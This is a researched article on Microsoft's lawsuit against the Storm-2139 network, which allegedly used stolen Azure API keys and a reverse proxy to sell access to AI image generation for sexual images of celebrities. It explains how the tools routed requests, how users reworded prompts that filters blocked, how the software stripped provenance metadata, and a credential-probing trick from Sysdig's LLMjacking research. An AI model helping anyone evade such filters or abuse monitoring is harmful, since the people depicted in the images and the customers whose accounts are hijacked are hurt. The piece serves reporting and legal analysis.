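# Steven Masada and Microsoft's lawsuit against the Storm-2139 network

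## Steven Masada, the Digital Crimes Unit and the theft of AI access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, which lets cloud customers run OpenAI's models. It also alleged that they had sold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

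Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff, in court filings and in posts such as *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, which named the four. Microsoft's claims are allegations except where a court or an outside source has confirmed them. Steven Masada, the lawyer who leads Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), wrote that post and the earlier one that made the suit public.

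### Masada's career and posts

Before joining Microsoft, Masada spent more than twelve years as a federal prosecutor in the U.S. attorney's office in Seattle, where he eventually led the cybercrime and intellectual property team, according to an undated biography, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Steven Masada*. Earlier, he clerked for Judge Richard Tallman on the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals and practised commercial litigation at a private firm. At Microsoft, he first worked on the team that advises on government surveillance and lawful access to customers' data.

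His best documented case as a prosecutor concerned FIN7, a hacking group that stole millions of payment card numbers from American restaurants, hotels and other businesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Hacking Group Sentenced for Scheme* lists him as one of two prosecutors of Denys Iarmak, a Ukrainian hacker who received five years in prison in April 2022. He had left by May 2023, when the department gave an award to the team that investigated and prosecuted FIN7. The department's *Team from Western Washington honored for investigation and prosecution* calls him a former prosecutor.

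The Iarmak case is a useful comparison for Masada's current work. Iarmak worked for FIN7 from about November 2016 to November 2018. Thai police arrested him in Bangkok a year later at the request of the United States. He at first fought extradition, and he was sentenced more than three years after he had stopped working for the group. All three FIN7 members whom the Seattle office convicted were travelling abroad when police caught them. The U.S. Department of Justice also noted that FIN7's members knew their colleagues had been arrested and kept attacking American companies, which is a reason to doubt that a lawsuit will frighten a group like this.

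Microsoft's pages give Masada two titles. On 10 January 2025, he signed *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* as Assistant General Counsel. The Council of Europe's undated biography, *Steven Masada*, lists him as "Assistant General Counsel and Director". He is now Associate General Counsel and General Manager of the Digital Crimes Unit. Microsoft's index of the unit's posts, *The Digital Crimes Unit*, puts the newer title on all of his posts, including those he wrote under the old one, so it doesn't show when the title changed. The change probably came between May and October 2026, because the reading list in Piracy Monitor's *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft* still credits his post of 19 May 2026 to an Assistant General Counsel.

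The index holds twelve posts by Masada, from November 2024 to October 2026. Most announce a court order or a seizure, and Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the operations behind most of them. The press also covered the two most recent operations. *Microsoft takes down 'EvilTokens' hacker service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a phishing service that appeared on the messaging app Telegram in February 2026. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) covers the October action.

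| Date | Title (cut at the colon) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Nov 2024 | Targeting the cybercrime supply chain | Fake ONNX, a seller of phishing kits |
| 10 Jan 2025 | Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content | Storm-2139 |
| 27 Feb 2025 | Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI | Storm-2139 |
| 21 May 2025 | Disrupting Lumma Stealer | Malware that steals passwords and financial data |
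| 5 Jun 2025 | Cross-border collaboration | A scam network that preyed on older adults |
| 16 Sep 2025 | Microsoft seizes 338 websites to disrupt rapidly growing 'RaccoonO365' phishing service | A seller of kits that imitate Microsoft's sign-in pages |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Microsoft disrupts global cybercrime subscription service responsible for millions in fraud losses | RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual computers |
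| 4 Mar 2026 | Defending the gates | Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that defeats multi-factor login |
| 19 May 2026 | Disrupting Fox Tempest | A service that made malware look like verified software |
| 24 Jun 2026 | Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI | Amadey and StealC, two malware tools |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Disrupting EvilTokens | A phishing service with built-in AI |
| 14 Oct 2026 | Disrupting the service economy behind transnational cybercrime operations | YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man, three phishing platforms |

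Storm-2139 is the only case on the list in which access to an AI model was for sale, though several of the other groups used AI to write or aim their attacks. Like the others, it was part of a larger market. An attacker today "no longer needs to build an attack from scratch", Masada told CyberScoop, since each component is available from some vendor. In his Tycoon 2FA post, published by Microsoft (2026), he writes that criminals combine these services, so the loss of one can hurt the users of several. This is why Microsoft prefers to sue suppliers.

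### How a DCU civil action works

Microsoft set up the unit in 2008, when the worst malware took its instructions from websites with registered domain names. Richard Boscovich, another former federal prosecutor, who leads the unit's litigation, said in a Microsoft interview (2025) that registering a domain is in effect leasing property. Courts already had rules for the forfeiture of property used for wrongdoing, and Boscovich thought a private company could apply the same reasoning in a civil suit. An early target was Rustock, a network of infected computers that sent billions of spam emails a day. The unit has filed around 40 cases since 2008, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026).

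A typical action begins with months of investigation, which sometimes includes buying the service under investigation. The Hacker News (2026) reported from court documents that in the Fox Tempest case, Microsoft worked with a "cooperative source" to buy and test the service in early 2026. According to a feature Microsoft published in May 2025, the Storm-2139 investigation began on a Friday in July 2024, when the company's AI incident team noticed someone using a customer's stolen access code to make sexualized pictures of celebrities. The team revoked the code, and then more stolen codes turned up on an anonymous message board.

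The lawyers next file a complaint under seal, which temporarily keeps it off the public record. If they know the defendants only by online aliases, they sue "John Does", placeholder names for people whom the plaintiff cannot yet identify or does not want to. With the complaint, they request a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can grant without hearing the other side. Boscovich calls this secrecy the key to the method, because defendants who got notice would "just move everything off the domain". Under the federal rules, such an order expires after fourteen days unless the judge extends it. For a longer-lasting order, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case is pending but can be granted only after notice to the defendants.

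Once it has the order, Microsoft takes over the domains and redirects visitors and infected machines to a server it controls, called a sinkhole. In malware cases, Microsoft can use the sinkhole's logs to find out whose computers need cleaning. In the Storm-2139 case, Masada wrote that the seized website would help the company gather evidence about the people behind the operation, work out how they made money, and find more of their infrastructure to disrupt.

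The court unseals the file only after the seizure, and Microsoft then publishes a post, usually by Masada. If the seizure and publicity reveal any real names, the company amends its complaint to replace John Does with named defendants. Microsoft cannot arrest or charge anyone, but it can refer suspects to the police. Naming suspects publicly can conflict with referring them. In February 2025 Microsoft said it had identified two members of Storm-2139 in Illinois and Florida, but it withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

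Most defendants of this kind never reply. The plaintiff can then ask for a default judgment, which ends the case without a trial and can make the injunction permanent. When deciding whether to grant one, a court generally treats the complaint's factual allegations as admitted, except for the amount of damages. A default judgment against a hacker abroad therefore gives Microsoft lasting legal control of a domain, but it is weak evidence that the hacker did what the complaint alleges, because nobody has disputed the allegations.

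The unit has since added ways to avoid starting over each time a group rebuilds. One is a court monitor, whom the judge appoints to oversee a case after it closes. When Microsoft finds a new domain that fits criteria set in advance, the monitor can hold a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours and order the domain taken down, according to Microsoft's Boscovich. Another method needs no lawsuit. Malware often contains Microsoft's own programming interfaces, the commands through which one program calls on another, so the company sends hosting firms copyright notices like those film studios send about pirated films. Boscovich credits the idea to *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which he takes to have held that such interfaces are copyrightable. The Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and ruled for Google on fair use.

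Microsoft sues people who will probably never appear in court or pay damages mainly because the court's order affects other parties. A registry or hosting company in the United States has to obey a federal judge even if the defendant in Tehran or Hanoi never opens the complaint. A civil suit also lets Microsoft choose when to act, while a prosecutor must wait for a suspect to travel somewhere they can be arrested. Suing can produce information too. Microsoft said that the first filing against Storm-2139 helped it learn more about the group, whose members began to blame one another once the case was public.

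Microsoft also has a commercial motive, though Masada's posts dwell on protecting the public. Customers may take their business elsewhere if thieves can use their accounts at will. Masada also gives deterrence as a reason for suing, which is much harder to demonstrate than the seizure of a domain. His own investigators can be modest about what a takedown achieves. "Obviously it's just a disruption," Maurice Mason of the DCU told CyberScoop about Fox Tempest, and he expected the customers to move to something else. Microsoft says on its general page about the unit that its work with police forces has led to more than 780 arrests and the seizure of over $35 million in cryptocurrency. These are the company's own totals, and they do not separate arrests that resulted from a lawsuit from those police would have made anyway.

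### API keys, guardrails and LLMjacking

Members of Storm-2139 allegedly stole API keys. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. The service carries out the request and bills the account the key belongs to, ordinarily without checking who sent it. If a developer publishes code that contains a key, anyone who reads the code can use the service at the account holder's expense. According to Microsoft, the keys in this case came from Azure customers who had left them exposed on a public platform.

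Guardrails are the filters, monitoring and usage rules meant to stop an AI service from producing prohibited content. Masada says Microsoft's guardrails work in the model, in the cloud platform that runs it, and in the application the user sees. A filter on an image generator, for instance, may reject any prompt that contains a celebrity's name. A cruder safeguard is that the provider knows its customers and can close the account of one who keeps breaking the rules. A stolen key defeats that safeguard because the abuse appears under an innocent company's name, and when the provider cancels the key, the thief switches to another stolen key.

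LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run someone else's paid AI service. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024, naming the practice after its first known targets, large language models (LLMs). Sysdig's researchers had watched intruders break into a system through an outdated version of Laravel, a common framework for building websites, and steal cloud credentials. The intruders then tried to reach Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the victim's cloud account. To test the credentials quietly, they sent requests with an impossible maximum answer length of minus one. The service returned an error about the length if the account could use the model, and denied access if it could not. Neither reply cost anything or produced any text. Sysdig also found signs that the intruders meant to sell access through a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests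 between the buyers and the AI service without showing the buyers the credentials.

Sysdig estimated that the theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. A victim's account could process up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) a minute in each of four cloud regions, at about 1.6 cents per thousand tokens. That makes $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, per region, and $46,080 for all four. This is the maximum, which assumes that thieves use the account at full capacity all day, and Sysdig did not observe any victim paying it. The trade is attractive because the seller has no computing costs, so almost any price is profit, and the buyer gets an expensive model at a discount under somebody else's name. The account's owner may learn of the theft only when the invoice comes, or when the provider asks about pornography generated through the account.

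Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* applied the word "LLMjacking" to Microsoft's case and described the network as exploiting vulnerabilities in Azure's AI services. That description is misleading about how the keys were stolen. Microsoft alleges that the defendants collected keys that customers had left exposed in public, then built software to profit from them. It does not allege that anyone broke into Azure to get the keys.

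## How Storm-2139 is said to have obtained and resold AI access

Microsoft gives its fullest account of the scheme in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which it filed on 27 February 2025, the day it named the four defendants. Its lawyers are more cautious than Masada about where the keys came from. In January Masada wrote that the group had used credentials "scraped from public websites", and in his February Microsoft post he wrote "public sources". The complaint says nobody knows exactly how the defendants got all of the keys. It mentions that keys leak through public code and data breaches, and a footnote adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data.

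These accounts are compatible if the group scraped some of its keys and got others elsewhere. The press has blurred the difference between them. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* attributes the scraping claim to Microsoft's original complaint, but the words it quotes are from Masada's February post. The Hacker News' *AI for Harmful Content Creation* (2025), which drew on the original court documents, reported that the method was unknown. Microsoft says the keys belonged to several of its customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

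### From stolen key to finished image

The scheme, as Microsoft describes it, used two pieces of software. One was a program for requesting images, which ran on the user's own computer. The user typed a description into a form and chose a few options, so people who could not write code could still use a stolen key. The defendants allegedly offered the program on a public web page. The Hacker News reported that the account hosting its source code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, was created on 8 November 2023. This was more than eight months before Microsoft noticed anything, although the account's age does not show when anyone first used a stolen key.

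The other piece was a reverse proxy, the kind of go-between server that Sysdig had found in its own LLMjacking case. The program sent each request to the proxy, which forwarded it to Azure. Together, the two tools attached a stolen key and the other account details Azure required, so the request looked like it came from a paying customer. Azure accepted the key and ran its filters. If the prompt passed, Azure made the picture and returned a web address for it. The proxy fetched the picture, saved a copy on an Amazon Web Services computer in Virginia, recorded the prompt and sent the result back to the user. The proxy also recorded when the filters blocked a prompt.

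Microsoft says it designed Azure to deliver images only to the address that the key's owner had specified, and that the two tools in effect changed the destination. The copies in Virginia helped investigators by leaving evidence that a court order could reach. They also put part of the operation on American soil, which Microsoft uses to argue that a Virginia court can hear the case. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the company had also won early access to evidence and the right to preserve it at the places hosting the infrastructure.

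### Creators, providers and users

In a February 2025 Microsoft post, Masada divides Storm-2139 into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. The four named people do not fit neatly into these groups.

Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran, allegedly controlled the web page and the source code of the image program and had stolen Azure keys. In undated slides for American state legislators, Microsoft describes four unnamed "key adversaries", and the one who created the image program matches Yadegarnia. Although that description suggests a creator, Masada's chart lists Yadegarnia as a provider, perhaps because Microsoft's slides use that word for people who built tools and websites for the users.

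The chart shows only two creators. One is an unnamed American, probably the same person as a suspect in Illinois who, Jessica Lyons of The Register reported from the court filings, wrote the proxy software. The other is Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong, who allegedly adapted the proxy to work with Google's cloud and had what appear to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft does not list Yuen among the people who entered Azure without permission, so its case against him rests on the shared software and his alleged role in the wider group. Google would have suffered much of the direct harm.

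The allegations against Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom, and Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam, are worded almost identically. Each allegedly had proxy websites, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy that reached Azure and several other companies' AI services. According to the slides, one of the unnamed adversaries managed the web pages through which people reached the proxies, and another operated a particular proxy. An email to Microsoft's lawyers gives Tấn a nickname similar to that proxy's name, so Krysiak probably managed the pages. A fifth alleged provider, whom Microsoft has not named, appears to live in Austria and had links to the website that Microsoft seized.

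The complaint also covers seven unnamed users, though a May 2025 Microsoft feature article puts the number at ten. Four of the seven allegedly made sexual images of celebrities. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into Azure without permission but do not seem to have made anything that Microsoft prohibits. They may simply have wanted to pay less for an expensive service.

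How much anyone paid is unclear. Masada wrote that providers often offered "varying tiers of service and payment". In the complaint, Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia, Tấn, Krysiak, the person in Austria "and/or Yuen" sold access, but it gives no prices, sales figures or number of buyers. The only public price comes from an anonymous message to Microsoft's lawyers. CyberScoop reported that the message described a chat server, allegedly run by Krysiak, that offered Azure access for over $100. Masada's post reproduces what appears to be the same message, which mentions a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The sender also insisted that the people Microsoft had first sued "don't even sell anything". The sender may have been a rival or a member shifting the blame, so these figures are only leads. Still, Krysiak and Tấn were not among the three alleged providers in the original suit, and Microsoft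 added both a few weeks later.

Microsoft says the group also targeted other AI companies, but it names only Google. The Hacker News article on the case mentions Anthropic, Mistral and others, but that list comes from separate research by Sysdig from May 2024. The complaint does not link Storm-2139 to those companies by name.

### Which protections failed

Microsoft's complaint describes several layers of protection on Azure OpenAI. Customers had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, give accurate names and accept its rules. Each request also needed a valid credential, usually an API key of 52 random characters, which nobody could realistically guess.

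Requests made with a key still passed through filters. Classifiers, models that sort content into categories, checked prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rated the severity of what they found as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the service also rewrote image prompts to make them safer, for instance when they described public figures. OpenAI had earlier removed the most explicit material from DALL-E's training data.

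Abuse monitoring worked over a longer period and used software to measure how often a customer's requests produced harmful content and how severe it was. Microsoft normally kept prompts and outputs for up to thirty days, and authorised employees could read those the software flagged. If they confirmed a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

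The key was the safeguard that failed outright. Once thieves had a valid key, the eligibility check and the contract were useless too, because the thieves had never applied for the service or agreed to its terms.

The filters did better, as they kept checking requests made with stolen keys and blocked some of them. But users reworded blocked prompts, and thousands of harmful images got through. Microsoft has not published how many prompts its filters stopped, so their failure rate can't be calculated.

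Another weakness was that any warning email prompted by monitoring or human review would have gone to the customer whose key was stolen. Microsoft also lets some approved customers switch off abuse monitoring, and then stores none of their prompts. It has not said whether any of the stolen keys belonged to such customers, or whether the alarm in July 2024 came from its software, a human reviewer or an outside tip.

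In its complaint, Microsoft puts some of the responsibility on its customers. It quotes its own advice to check code for keys before publishing it, and to use Microsoft Entra ID, which verifies the identity of a user or program, for serious work. But it also says that keys are the default way to log in to most Azure services. Some of the quoted advice warns about unauthorized use of "your search service", so Microsoft seems to have written at least that part for another product. Entra ID login information can also be stolen, and according to The Hacker News, the original court documents described the use of stolen Entra ID login information alongside the keys.

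### Dates, numbers and image metadata

Microsoft says it discovered the abuse on a Friday afternoon in late July 2024. The first exact date it gives for the alleged fraud is Friday, 26 July, so the dates in the complaint seem to start when Microsoft began looking. Microsoft says only that the scheme itself began some time before July.

Microsoft alleges that the defendants used stolen keys on many occasions between 26 July and 18 August, and that the scheme ran until at least 17 September. The company says the scheme would have continued longer if it had not cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials. By its own account, Microsoft had cut off this access about three months before it sued on 19 December. One sentence of the complaint says the scheme lasted until "at least January 2025 DATE". "DATE" looks like an unfilled placeholder, and the complaint does not describe what the defendants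 did that month.

Microsoft puts the output at "thousands" of harmful images and has given no exact count. In its slides for legislators, Microsoft says it replaced 379 compromised keys. One customer can have several keys, so fewer than 379 customers may have had keys compromised.

Descriptions of the images vary. The complaint is mostly about sexual images of celebrities and misogynistic content. Microsoft's May 2025 feature adds violent and hateful images and says that people of color were among the targets. Microsoft's slides also list children among the targets of abusive images, which the complaint does not allege. Lyons wrote of deepfake videos, but the complaint describes only still pictures. Masada kept the images and prompts out of the court filings to stop them from spreading further, so outsiders cannot check Microsoft's count or its descriptions.

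Azure attaches a record called Content Credentials to each image it generates, identifying the service that made it. The record follows a standard from an industry coalition that Microsoft helped found. Microsoft says that copies on the Virginia computer still carried the record, and that it helped establish the origin of many of the images investigators found.

The defendants' software could remove this provenance metadata (information about where a file came from) and substitute its own, so an image found elsewhere on the internet might carry no trace of Azure. Even when intact, the metadata shows which service made an image but not who requested it. To identify that person, investigators would need other evidence, such as the proxy's logs or an account that the person controlled.

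### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft's most urgent task was to replace the keys and tell the affected customers. It also helped them improve their security. According to the Microsoft feature, the company has addressed the ways users got around its filters.

The slides for legislators list more measures. Microsoft added alerts to Defender, its security software, and built internal tools for detecting fraud and abuse. It improved its monitoring of public online discussion, a sensible step because some of the stolen keys had appeared on a message board. It wrote guidance for people investigating AI cases, and it reported abusive images and prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. It also added a requirement on finding and managing API keys to the security rules its engineers follow when building software.

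Most of these measures help Microsoft notice a stolen key sooner or block more of a thief's requests. None of the listed measures changes the default that lets anyone with a key use the account.

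## The lawsuit: defendants, legal claims and court orders

Microsoft filed its complaint (case 1:24-cv-02323) in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024, and the case went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case as a trademark suit, though only one of the seven claims relies on trademark law. While the file was under seal, the judge issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a website. The court made the file public on 10 January 2025.

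A preliminary injunction followed the restraining order. In his February Microsoft post, Masada does not date the injunction and attributes the seizure to both orders. But a company spokesperson had told CyberScoop in January that the restraining order allowed the seizure, so the injunction presumably let Microsoft keep what it had already seized.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed its amended complaint, still marked "proposed". It shows signs of haste. The lawyers dated it 2024, spelled the seized website's domain two different ways, and skipped from six to nine when numbering their closing list of requests. The judge probably accepted it, since by December 2025 Law360 was listing the case under a caption taken from the amended version.

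The amended complaint is the latest confirmed step in the case. There is no public report of service on the four named people, or of a default, judgment, dismissal or criminal charges. Law360 listed none of its own coverage after January 2025. In July 2026, Microsoft's list of past operations mentioned only the seizure in this case, but its entry for Fake ONNX reported prison sentences in Egypt, so Microsoft would probably have announced a conviction here too. The court's docket may contain unreported routine filings.

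### The defendants

Microsoft first sued ten John Does, whom it described as three providers and seven users. The amended complaint names Arian Yadegarnia, alias "Fiz", of Iran; Ricky Yuen, alias "CG-Dot", of Hong Kong; Alan Krysiak, alias "Drago", of the United Kingdom; and Phát Phùng Tấn, alias "Asakuri", of Vietnam. Yadegarnia was Doe 1 in the original suit. Doe 3, who appears to live in Austria, is missing from the new caption, but Microsoft makes claims against this person throughout. Including Doe 3 and the seven unnamed users, there are twelve defendants. Microsoft describes three of those users as newly discovered and does not explain what happened to the three they replaced.

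Doe 2 turned out to live in Illinois. Microsoft dropped its claims against this person "without prejudice", so it can bring them again. It said it wanted to avoid "potential entanglements" if civil and criminal cases ran side by side. Such entanglements are common. A suspect may refuse to answer questions in the civil case for fear of self-incrimination, and the exchange of evidence can reveal what investigators know. Microsoft still identifies Doe 2 to the court as an alleged member of the racketeering enterprise, but is not suing this person. The complaint does not mention the suspect in Florida.

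In January, Masada had called the group "foreign-based". The original complaint placed all three providers outside the United States, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025). Microsoft was wrong about Doe 2. Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for the new information, so the early access to evidence that the court granted it probably exposed the mistake. The other locations could also be wrong, since Microsoft says only that each of the four named defendants "appears to reside" in a given place.

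### The seven claims

The claims do not all apply to everyone, as the amended complaint by Microsoft makes clear.

| Claim | Named defendants | Unnamed defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn | Provider in Austria, all seven users |
| DMCA, circumvention | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn | Provider in Austria, all seven users |
| DMCA, trafficking in tools | All four | Provider in Austria |
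| False designation of origin | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn | Provider in Austria, four users |
| Racketeering | All four | Provider in Austria, four users |
| Trespass to chattels | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn | Provider in Austria, all seven users |
| Tortious interference | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn | Provider in Austria, all seven users |

Microsoft's computer fraud claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Under the part it cites, Microsoft must show that the defendants intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization and so caused both damage and loss. A private plaintiff relying on financial loss must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft says its computers were closed to anyone without a customer's credentials, that its staff and lawyers spent months on the investigation and repairs, and that the stolen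 service alone was worth more than $5,000.

Microsoft's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is probably its strongest, because someone who uses a stolen key clearly has no permission. The claim is weaker on "damage", which the act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, because Microsoft describes its costs in much more detail than any such harm. Microsoft also asks for punitive damages, although the act provides only for compensatory ones.

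Microsoft makes two copyright claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The section bans bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans trafficking in tools designed mainly for that purpose. Microsoft says the works are its own Azure software, including the filters, and that the system of API keys controls access to them. It accuses the people who sent requests with stolen keys of bypassing that control, and the alleged providers of supplying the tools. The trafficking claim is an odd fit for Yuen, because the version of the proxy that Microsoft attributes to him was for Google's cloud.

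A plaintiff can choose fixed statutory damages instead of proving its actual losses. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 violations under each claim, at $200 to $2,500 apiece. That comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim, or $1 million to $12.5 million if the court awarded both in full. Microsoft does not explain how it counted 2,500. The figure is consistent with its allegation of "thousands" of images, but an image is not the same as an act of circumvention, and blocked prompts may also count. The closing list of requests asks for actual damages and the defendants' profits but not statutory damages, perhaps because items are missing from the list.

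**False designation of origin.** The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, forbids using a mark in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. The Content Credentials in the images carry Microsoft's trademark. Microsoft argues that people could therefore think it had endorsed the images, and that the association tarnishes its famous name.

This claim is difficult because the label was true: Azure made the images and attached the label itself. Microsoft therefore has to argue that the label misled people about whether it approved the images, although most viewers never open the metadata containing it. Microsoft's allegation that the defendants' software could remove the metadata does not help, because an image without the label cannot mislead anyone in this way.

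The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), written to fight organised crime, lets a private plaintiff recover triple its losses plus legal fees. To win its RICO claim, Microsoft must show that the defendants conducted an enterprise through a pattern of crimes that injured Microsoft's business or property. It alleges two kinds of crime: wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, and access device fraud, the misuse of codes that open an account.

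To establish an enterprise, Microsoft relies mostly on the shared tools and on how providers and users depended on each other. It says that at least two defendants are known associates, a modest claim about an organisation of this size. Another problem is that the frauds Microsoft dates precisely span less than eight weeks, from 26 July to 17 September 2024. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), the Supreme Court held that crimes over a few weeks or months do not form a pattern if they carry no threat of future crimes. This explains why Microsoft insists that the group would resume as soon as it found new keys, and predicts that discovery will reveal earlier and later frauds.

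Microsoft had used the act before. In December 2023, a New York federal court found that Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group selling fraudulent Microsoft accounts, had likely violated it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Wins Takedown Court Order for Phony Account Seller* (2023). Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* describes another racketeering claim in Microsoft's case over code-signing certificates.

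Microsoft extended this idea in the Amadey-StealC case of June 2026. Different criminals developed the two malware tools, but Microsoft found that the tools relied on the same infrastructure and treated them as one conspiracy. It writes that it used RICO "to charge anyone involved across the operation", although a company can only sue, not bring criminal charges. The court papers in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) show that it filed in the Southern District of Florida on 10 June, won a restraining order the next day and had a preliminary injunction by 7 July. The racketeering claim in the Storm-2139 case similarly covers Yuen, whom Microsoft does not accuse of entering Azure.

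**Trespass to chattels** is an old Virginia claim that covers intentional interference with someone else's movable property, here Microsoft's servers. Microsoft says the defendants burdened its computers, made it spend time and money, and hurt its goodwill. The burden on the computers fits the claim best, but Microsoft does not measure it, and a few thousand images would be a tiny load for a cloud company.

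To prove tortious interference under Virginia law, Microsoft must show that the defendants knew of a valid contract, intentionally caused a breach and did harm as a result. It relies on its contracts with the customers whose keys the group stole, and says the group drained those customers' accounts. It does not identify a breach and says only that the parties found the contracts harder to perform. It might find a breach in the customer agreement it quotes, which makes customers responsible for any use that breaks the rules. Microsoft does not press that argument, which its customers would be unlikely to welcome.

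### Jurisdiction over people abroad

A court needs some connection between a defendant and the place where the court sits. Microsoft argues that the defendants chose to connect themselves to Virginia by using web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", because the companies that run both registries are in Reston, Virginia. It also cites the Amazon computer in Virginia that stored copies of the images.

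The computer is a better argument for jurisdiction in Virginia than the ".net" address. Every ".net" address depends on the registry in Reston, so if the address were enough, a Virginia court could hear a case against almost anyone who used one. The ".org" argument is weaker still, because the page was on Rentry, a public site for posting text, and Rentry's owners chose that address.

Microsoft can also fall back on Rule 4(k)(2) of the federal civil rules, which lets a court hearing a federal claim count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction. Microsoft lists as contacts its own servers, Amazon's, and those of Cloudflare, the internet company that carried traffic between the proxy and Azure. The argument is stronger against people who repeatedly sent requests to American computers than against Yuen, and the rule does not by itself cover the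 two claims under Virginia law.

None of this matters much for the seizure, because the court has power over the ".net" registry in Reston in any case.

### Content filters as copyright locks

Most of the copyright case concerns the keys, but Microsoft also alleges, in one sentence, that the defendants got around its content filters and so gained access to parts of its software that Azure would otherwise have denied them. If that is right, a person who tricks an AI system into producing a forbidden picture may be breaking copyright law, even if they use their own key.

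Under Section 1201, a measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply information, or a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a court's application of this test to robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated programs to stay away. The court held that the file was merely a request. A program could ignore it and read the page without applying any information, process or treatment.

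An API key easily meets that test. A filter is harder to classify. It is more than a request because it can block a prompt, but the user does not give it any authorized information. It checks what the user has written and allows or blocks it. By then the prompt has already passed the key check and reached Microsoft's software. The filter withholds pictures, in which Microsoft does not claim copyright.

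Other courts have distinguished access to a work from what a person does with it afterwards. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites *Hattler v. Ashton*, a 2017 California decision that the ban on circumvention should not cover technology that allows access to a work but restricts copying. The comparison is imperfect because AI filters restrict use rather than copying, which is even further from the locks Congress had in mind. An August 2026 order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026) describes the act's purpose as easing the problems of enforcing copyright in the digital age, which is different from the worthy aim of preventing sexual images of celebrities.

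Microsoft's best answer may be *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. The appeals court accepted that Blizzard's software for detecting such programs controlled access to the live game, even though players already had a copy on their computers. Microsoft could argue that its filters likewise control access to a working image generator. But the decision comes from a different federal circuit, so it does not bind a Virginia judge.

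Two months before Microsoft sued, the U.S. Copyright Office considered a related request from researchers, who wanted an exemption from section 1201 to test the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including whether the systems produce sexually explicit material. Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, advised against it in the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She thought the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not section 1201, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register's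 advice in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

That reasoning could weaken Microsoft's claim. If section 1201 does not bar researchers from testing an AI system's limits, it is hard to see why rewording a blocked prompt should violate it. If Microsoft is right, the researchers did need the exemption, and a well-meaning tester could owe at least $200 for each successful attempt. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, had supported one for AI research. However, the Office was deciding whether to grant an exemption and did not rule on Microsoft's filters, and a court could disagree with its reasoning.

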